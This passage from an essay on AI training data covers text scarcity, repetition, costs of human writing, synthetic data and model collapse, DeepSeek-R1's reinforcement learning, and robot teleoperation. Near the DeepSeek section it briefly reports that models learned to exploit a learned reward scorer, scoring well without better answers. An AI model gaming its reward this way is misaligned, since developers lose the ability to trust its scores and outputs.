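tokens. Demand reaches the stock in 2028 in the median case, when the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

Outsiders can't easily check how close developers have come, because many don't publish the size of their training sets. OpenAI didn't for GPT-4, and Google didn't for Gemini Ultra. But the formula allows a rough estimate. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The best size for a training set at that scale is about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the effective stock. Epoch AI likewise reports that the largest models use tens of trillions of words. The computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the best size for a training set grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. At that rate it would reach 300 trillion tokens around the start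 of 2028, about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

The date could easily be wrong by a year or more. Developers often train a model on more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter makes the date a year earlier. On the other hand, reasoning models such as Grok 4 spend part of their computing on reinforcement learning, which uses little new text. Epoch AI's page on training sets gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year, which is higher than the rate in the 2024 forecast. Growing that fast from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, a training set would have reached 300 trillion in the second half of 2026, but that is about seven times the size estimated from Grok 4's computing.

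### Using the same text more than once

The effective stock includes repeated use of the same text, so it matters how much a model learns from a text the second or tenth time. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than another trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

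They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimated at 15.4. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, about 94% at this value of R*.

| Passes through the text | Value, as a multiple of the unique text |
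|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic. After enough passes, a model overfits, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting other text. The formula can't represent this, because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated the constants after removing runs in which the model had got worse, including some with 44 passes. They expected better settings to prevent the problem.

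Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting instead. The simplest version of their formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and D counts every token processed, including repeats. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the cost of having too small a model and the third is the cost of too little text. The last term is the new one. It grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases.

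They tested a more detailed version by training the models that each formula predicted would do best. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the 2023 formula favoured a model of 950 million parameters trained for 7 passes, and theirs favoured a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

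Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly, by checking how much fresh text a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. A token's second appearance was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh token. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes. Five passes therefore made the text worth three times its length (once for the first pass, and half for each of the other four), whereas the 2023 formula gives 4.5 times. With 300 tokens per parameter, the value didn't fall to half until about ten passes.

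When the amount of unique text stayed the same, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the unique text in proportion to the model's size, the best number of passes barely changed, so a frontier model, which is far larger still, may still be able to use repeated text.

Training methods also affect how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with limited text and unlimited computing. They started with 200 million tokens and found, like Lovelace and colleagues, that the usual approach of more passes and more parameters eventually made the model worse. They then raised the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so makes memorisation harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, performance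 kept improving as models grew larger. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues improved their results further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated that with unlimited computing the factor would be 5.17.

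They also tried this on mathematical text, using an existing model with 3 billion parameters. Eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion. Other kinds of model may also get more from scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion language models do, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time.

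These methods let developers use more computing in place of more text, which helps because computing is growing much faster than the supply of text. It is unclear how well they would work at full scale, because Kim and colleagues' largest set of web text had 1.6 billion tokens, about one nine-thousandth of Llama 3's. If demand grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, even a fivefold cut in the text needed would postpone the shortage by only two years.

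### The cost of writing it again

If developers did have to commission text, the cost would depend on how fast people write and what they earn. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) uses these two figures to estimate the cost of paying people to write as much text as existing training sets contain. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. They noted that their own paper took considerably longer to write than the roughly two hours this speed implies. At the assumed speed and wage, a 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours and cost $150.

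They applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at these wages, the text would typically have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model on it. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, an outlier. Of ten companies that had recently trained large models, three would have had to spend more than their annual revenue on the text, and another five more than a tenth of theirs.

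The cost of a trillion new tokens, or about 750 billion words, varies a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of a trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour | $1.6 billion |
| The households imagined for Cohen's scheme: 40 words a minute for half of each hour, at $30 an hour | $19 billion |
| 500 words an hour at $30 an hour | $45 billion |
| 80 cents a word, the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | $600 billion |

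The third row is closer to the pace of someone who has to think about what to write. The last row uses Kandpal and Raffel's figure of $32 million for the 40 million words of the *Britannica*'s fifteenth edition, excluding printing. Replacing the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would cost about $480 billion at the lowest rate and $13.5 trillion at 500 words an hour. So premise 3 of the original objection, about how the price of examples grows, was correct about text that people write to order, and developers avoided that cost only because so much text already existed.

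Replacement cost is a weaker measure of what text is worth. Kandpal and Raffel ignore differences in quality, so in their estimate a page of spam costs as much as a page of a textbook. They also compare the cost of a training set with the cost of a single training run, although the same text can be used to train any number of models, as Christiano pointed out about stored answers.

The value of additional ordinary text also falls as the amount already available rises. In the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss due to limited text is 1,488/D^0.353, where D is the number of training tokens. Doubling a training set of 15 trillion tokens reduces the loss by less than 0.01, while a loss of 1.87 would remain even with unlimited text and an unlimited model. Writing the extra 15 trillion tokens would cost $24 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rates, or $675 billion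 if writers produced 500 words an hour and earned $30 an hour. These training sets are far larger than the 900 billion tokens on which the formula was tested. The formula also concerns average predictions of web text, so it could understate the value of text about rare but important subjects. Even so, it's hard to see why anyone would commission ordinary prose on this scale.

Villalobos and colleagues reached the same view. They calculated that 10 million people, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as many as Common Crawl contains. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues thought paying for small amounts of particular kinds of text could be valuable, but was unlikely to be an economical way to add noticeably to the total stock.

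Muennighoff and colleagues mention that after filtering, one large multilingual collection contained only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Paying people to write as much again in one of these languages would mean roughly 75 million words, which at 500 words an hour and $30 an hour would cost about $4.5 million. The cost would probably be lower, because tokenisers tend to split words in such languages into more tokens, so fewer words would be needed. A government that wanted better models in its own language could afford new text on this scale.

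### Paying for text that already exists

Newspapers, universities and forum users bore the cost of producing the web text that developers used for free. Some of them now want developers to pay, but the writers of most web text still receive nothing. Fortune (June 2024) reported that technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, were competing for good sources of text and sometimes paying for them. Kandpal and Raffel list *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, Wiley and Reddit among the companies that have signed licensing agreements with developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since settled a lawsuit that authors brought over its use of their books.

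A licence can cost far less than commissioning the same text. A publisher with an archive has already paid its writers, so any fee is a gain unless the model takes away its readers. A developer has little reason to pay much for an archive if other text would do nearly as well. A trillion tokens equals nearly 11 million novels of 70,000 words. If copyright holders accepted $100 for each novel, an invented figure, licensing them all would cost $1.1 billion, less than Kandpal and Raffel's minimum for writing the text afresh. At $1,000 a novel, it would cost $11 billion, which only the richest developers could easily afford.

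How much developers must pay depends partly on the courts. When Kandpal and Raffel wrote, several American lawsuits were testing whether training on copyrighted text without permission counts as fair use, a legal exception that allows some unlicensed uses of other people's work. Defenders of the practice compare a model to a software engineer who learns a technique from a blog post, earns a promotion by using it, and owes the blogger nothing. Kandpal and Raffel think developers should nonetheless compensate the people whose work they use in commercial products. They acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice because web pages rarely identify who wrote them in a way that would let anyone pay the writer. They also accept that compulsory payment might leave only the wealthiest companies able to train large models, and suggest that royalties could spread the cost over time.

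Payment would make found demonstrations more expensive, but they would still differ from made-to-order ones because their price would depend on bargaining and the law rather than on how many hours the work took. Refusal may be a bigger problem for developers than price. A growing number of websites use a standard file to ask automated collectors not to access their pages. Some AI companies reportedly ignore these requests, but a developer that respects them has less text available than estimates of the stock suggest.

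### Signs of a shortage

A general shortage of text had not visibly slowed progress by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, was still rising by about 14 points a year in September. This is only weak evidence that text was still plentiful, because developers were also improving their models in other ways, including reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. Those methods could have hidden the effects of a shortage, and developers may have adopted them partly because of one.

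The way developers prepare their text is a clearer sign of a shortage. Lovelace and colleagues describe a trend towards filtering web pages aggressively, repeating the best collections more often than the rest, and finishing with a stage of training on text from particular fields. Developers would have less reason to repeat good text if they had plenty of it. The shortage is worse in mathematics, computer code and languages with few speakers, where a training run can easily need more text than exists. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available than a large model would need.

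Muennighoff and colleagues also found that one kind of text can partly make up for a shortage of another. They replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code, and its average score on English tasks did not fall. They suggested doubling a limited collection by adding code, then training on all of it four times, which they expected to work about as well as having eight times as much unique text. This helps when English text is scarce but code is plentiful. If both were scarce, repetition would be the only one of the two methods left.

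### The first token and the next

The original objection was that the cost of examples would keep an imitator from becoming generally useful. A shortage of new text can't have that effect, because existing text has already produced models that are useful for a wide range of tasks. If people stopped publishing, developers could still pretrain new models on the old collections, although those collections wouldn't cover later events.

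A shortage of new text threatens further improvement, so premise 4, that rival methods will succeed sooner or do better, now depends on a different comparison. In 2019 the comparison was between an imitator and a reinforcement learner, neither of which anyone had built. By 2026 a developer with a capable pretrained model could ask whether a billion dollars would improve it more if spent on new text or on computing, machine-written text or experts' demonstrations of particular tasks. If writers produce 500 words an hour and are paid $30 an hour, a billion dollars buys about 22 billion tokens, which would add 0.15% to Llama 3's training set. So small an addition would hardly matter if it were spread evenly over the subjects that people already write about, but it could matter a good deal if all of it concerned work that people rarely write down.

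## Training data that models make themselves, 2022 to 2026

Paying people to write a trillion new tokens would cost at least $1.6 billion, but a language model can write them very cheaply. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²¹ operations for a trillion tokens, which is one 250,000th of the estimate for Grok 4's training run. Developers call such text *synthetic data*. If models learned as much from it as from human text, neither the shortage of text nor the price of made-to-order demonstrations would matter much.

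Text written by a model may not give a successor any new knowledge, because everything a model writes comes from its parameters, its prompt and chance. If its training text never gave the boiling point of some compound, the model can't pass on the right figure, though it may well pass on a wrong one. The Self-Instruct experiment doesn't remove this doubt, because GPT-3 probably learned only a more useful format from its own answers.

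Any new information therefore has to come from outside the model or from extra computation. A developer can give the model a human document to rewrite, which supplies the facts, or check what the model writes, for instance by running its programs, and discard the failures. If a model answers a question correctly one time in 16, finding out which answer is right supplies 4 bits of information that its guesses did not contain. Finally, the model can use far more computation than usual to search through many possibilities, then learn to reach the result directly, an approach that AlphaGo Zero combined with checking.

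### Why rare content disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied training without any of these. They trained each model on text generated by the previous one and called the result *model collapse*. At first the models lose rare content, and eventually their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original text.

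This can happen even if every model is perfect. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains one that mentions a rare disease. A model learns the collection exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the disease. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the next model never learns that the disease exists, and neither does any model after it. If two or three of the new documents mention it, the disease is less likely to disappear in the next round, but it can still disappear in a later one.

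| Documents that mention the disease, out of 1,000 | Chance of losing it within 1 generation | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Real models also make mistakes, which models trained on their output learn. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. The spread eventually shrinks to nothing, and the average drifts away from the true one.

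The researchers also tested a language model, using Meta's small OPT-125m and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and the next generation trained on that output. Later generations did worse (the paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points"), but still far better than the model before fine-tuning. One prompt was about building medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, and the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

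When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Those models made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact. The models generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling at random, which probably made rare content disappear faster.

### Adding machine text without discarding human text

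Developers can keep their human text when they add machine text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that training sets have generally grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. If a developer keeps the original 1,000 documents in the example and adds 1,000 new ones each generation, later models can still train on the document about the rare disease. After nine additions it might be one in 10,000, which makes it harder to learn from.

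The researchers trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short stories for young children. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, the loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The size of the training set did not fully explain this difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when each replacement set was made as large as the accumulated one.

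They also proved a result for linear models, which fit a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Call the first model's error 1. If each generation trains only on new data from the last model, every generation adds another 1. If the data accumulate, only one part in i of the i-th training set is new. Its random noise therefore moves the line only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total after n generations is

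error = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error if new data replace old | Error if ever larger synthetic sets replace old data | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | 1.64 |

This shows that machine text need not ruin later models, but not that it helps them. In the linear case, training on the human data alone works best. Loss may have fallen in some of the language experiments because the models trained for longer, since the accumulating datasets gave them more text to process. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the original stories, so even the starting data contained no human writing.

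Accumulating data does not prevent all deterioration either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. They mention an earlier study in which a different type of image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a later proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

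### Rewriting human text

Developers usually have a model produce pretraining text by rewriting web pages, for example as encyclopaedia articles or lists of questions and answers. They seldom ask it to write from scratch. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote pages from Common Crawl, either in clear formal English or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from little more than keywords or an outline.

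With larger training sets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. A mixture containing one third textbook chapters overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

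The pattern is consistent with the idea that the source document supplies the information, and with collapse being a matter of degree. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, while the textbook chapters produced some of the degradation that the theory predicts. But they studied only one generation of machine text and judged the models mainly by their loss on ordinary English. Their web text was also unfiltered, so a developer might get some of the fivefold to tenfold gain by cleaning up bad pages.

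*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports gains on a broader set of tests. DatologyAI, which published the paper, had an interest in a good result because it sells data curation and the paper describes part of its product. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens of 60% web text and 40% DatologyAI's synthetic text, averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on web text alone. It matched the web-only model's final result after 23 billion tokens. However, DatologyAI made its synthetic text by rewriting carefully selected pages, while the web-only model trained on pages chosen with very little selection, so better source material could explain part of the difference.

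A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. A model trained on this text twice averaged 45.5%, while one trained on it once, along with a rewritten version of it, averaged 49.2%. In a related test, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition averaged only 46.2%.

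One possible reason a rewritten page can be worth more than a new one is that the rewriting model, which was trained on far more than 10 billion tokens, added facts of its own. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges this as a problem in a test where a model continued web pages instead of rewriting them. If the rewriter's knowledge were the main benefit, a larger rewriter should produce better training text, because it has learned more. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that it mostly didn't. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of rewritten and original text. The models averaged 15.3 points on 12 tests when the rewriter had 1 billion parameters and 14.8 when it had 27 billion. A rewriter with 270 million parameters was too weak, and the average fell to 13.8. Kang and colleagues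 likewise found no benefit from a 70-billion-parameter rewriter over an 8-billion-parameter one, although their smallest, with 3 billion, did worse.

The form of the rewriting mattered more. A model trained only on the web pages that Niklaus and colleagues rewrote scored 11.8, while one trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8.

| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
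|---|---|
| Mathematical problem with a worked solution | 15.3 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.8 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.3 |
| Article in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |

A model can turn a description into a demonstration by rewriting an article about rainfall as a mathematical problem that shows how to work something out from the figures. DatologyAI estimated that less than 3% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models by asking them questions. Rewriting can correct imbalances like this without any new facts.

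Two recent results make it harder to attribute all the gains from synthetic text to the rewriting model's broader training data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a method that generates synthetic text without copying a stronger model. On models with up to 2 billion parameters and very little human text, its synthetic text was worth up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the human text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) mentions a study in which a 3-billion-parameter model improved even though the model generating the synthetic text had been trained only on the same collection. So a model can learn more from a fixed amount of human text if it is also trained on that text in other forms.

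There is presumably a limit to how much useful training data a model can make from one chapter. The same survey of earlier work cites an experiment in which a 123-billion-parameter model wrote synthetic mathematics text from web pages, and the benefit levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well than smaller ones. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at the size of the leading models.

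Developers have trained models on synthetic text anyway. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of it for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee. These made up about two fifths of a 20-trillion-token collection, from which Arcee drew 17 trillion for training. Paying people to write 8 trillion tokens would cost about $13 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's lowest rates. DatologyAI still needed web pages to rewrite, which people had written for nothing.

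### Keeping only the right answers

If nobody has written down a solution to a problem, rewriting existing pages can't show a model how to solve it. Developers instead have the model attempt the problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained only on the synthetic data that passed a check did much better than models trained on all of it, and sometimes better than models trained on a full set of human-written examples.

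Synthetic data needs a good check, because a narrow one can itself cause model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that each have only a little data and judge synthetic examples by how well they match it. A perfect check would keep repeated training stable, but a narrow one rejects good examples of anything the organisation hasn't seen, so each round leaves less variety than the one before. A hospital that treats only adults, for example, might reject every accurate synthetic record of a child.

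Mathematics and programming have better checks, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run code on test cases. This gives a *checkable reward*, a score that a program can compute, which allows reinforcement learning without a person judging each attempt.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without the usual fine-tuning on examples. They asked the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it for a correct answer in the requested format, regardless of how it reasoned.

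For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training method scored each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, ignoring the reward for format. If only one is right, it gets +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

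Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. This was 1.6 passes through the questions, so there must have been about 208,000 different ones. The developers needed only these questions and their answers, while having people write 5.3 million solutions would have cost about $80 million, at the half hour per solution and $30 an hour assumed earlier.

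On the 2024 AIME, which was also used to test s1 and LIMO, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems in 30 to 23. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also came to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage of training, it began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. It was given no examples of this during the reinforcement learning, but its pretraining text surely included some, since people write "wait" when they notice a mistake.

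DeepSeek did not release R1-Zero as its main product, because its reasoning was hard to read, it mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at answering general questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. They followed this with reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on both reasoning and other tasks, and more reinforcement learning.

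| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following precise instructions, IF-Eval (%) | General helpfulness, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

With the examples alone, the model was worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. The examples mainly made the model more useful to people. After all the later stages, the final model was only about 2 percentage points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME, but far ahead on the other two tests. This fits what InstructGPT and LIMA suggested, that a few thousand examples are enough to set a model's style while its ability comes from something else.

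### New abilities or better selection

What that something else is became a matter of dispute. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Or it might only make the model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view on the basis of a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

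1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so even a small chance becomes a near certainty if k is large. The following invented case has two problems, A and B.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made this model over seven times as likely to be right the first time, but it lost the ability to solve B.

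Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their untrained versions did better with many. On one collection of scientific problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. The untrained model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained one could. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could easily have written them itself.

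The researchers recognised that lucky guesses could inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the untrained model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The results were similar on programming problems, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

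A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its original version however many attempts each was given. So demonstrations could add abilities where reinforcement learning, in these experiments, did not. This supports imitation, although the demonstrations came from a machine.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and left open whether much longer training would change it. Several later papers support their conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that such training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that the usual algorithms make no progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer, for the reason shown in the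 calculation of advantages above.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the inference from pass@k, because the total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. The paper tracks problems that the untrained model failed on all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, a noticeable fraction of these became solvable, including some from a test unlike the training set, but the model also became unable to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. When the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of problems, it outperformed its untrained version on difficult tests even with 256 attempts.

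This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues observed, but it doesn't prove that the untrained model couldn't solve those problems. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and training might have found and strengthened those rare successes.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how both sides could be right. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was out of its reach without learning any new steps. Similarly, a person who has learned to multiply two-digit numbers reliably can go on to multiply ten-digit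 ones.

The same reasoning suggests starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones as the model becomes able to solve them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting limits. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses more on what models lose. It recommends protecting problems that the untrained model solves only occasionally, because those are the problems where repeated attempts and a check are useful.

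The dispute matters more for forecasting than for using such a model. A model that, before this training, finds the right proof once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, and training that makes it right most of the time saves that person a great deal of work. For forecasting, if reinforcement learning only selects among solutions a model could already produce, it will stop helping once the model reliably finds the best of them, and further progress will need better pretraining or better demonstrations. According to the survey, success is "highly contingent" on how close the problem is to what the starting model can do. That seems right, and a model could still improve a great deal in small steps.

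### The human part of the work

R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero, but it needed pretraining on human text before it could learn from rewards. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game because even a random game of Go has a winner. A language model that chose tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. Pretraining had already brought R1-Zero to 15.6% on the AIME before it began learning from rewards.

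Premise 4 concerned whether rival methods would overtake imitation. Nobody debating it in 2019 seems to have considered that a rival method might need to start from a model trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning did reduce the need for human demonstrations, but as a later stage in training the same model. It replaced the worked solutions that a developer might otherwise have bought, but not the trillions of words that people had already written.

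Reinforcement learning also replaced human demonstrations only where a program could recognise a right answer. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score mathematics or programming, because models learn to exploit such a scorer during long training. They had to use one for general helpfulness, and trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use led R1 to find ways of scoring well without giving better answers. For tasks that are difficult to score reliably, of which they give writing as an example, they still had people prepare examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

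## Work for which demonstrations must still be bought, 2022 to 2026

If language models avoided the cost objection because people had already written trillions of words, the objection should still apply to work that nobody has recorded. Robotics is a good test because people do physical tasks such as folding shirts every day without recording how their hands move.

### Steering robots by hand

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a Google robot with one arm and a gripper to follow instructions in an office kitchen, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. They used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 human demonstrations of more than 700 instructions, or about 186 per instruction. The model succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training set.

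The parts of the model that processed camera images and written instructions were free because they had already learned from existing pictures and text. But nobody had published examples of how to move this particular arm. Most of the expense came from having to do the tasks through a robot. The team measured that a person took two to four seconds to do such tasks by hand, so one person could do all 130,000 in 72 to 144 hours, not counting the time to put things back.

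Robot demonstrations are usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot by remote control while a computer records the cameras and the motors. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) explains that each operator needs a robot, usually can't feel what it is touching, and produces many recordings that are useless for training. China had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025. In Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand* (2026), a researcher there says that the equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set and that hours of slow, repetitive movement gave operators joint pain.

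Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compared the supply of teleoperated robot recordings with the data available to language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. That is plausible, since reading Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take about 86,000 years. The largest set of teleoperated robot data he knew of contained about one year of recordings, which companies had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

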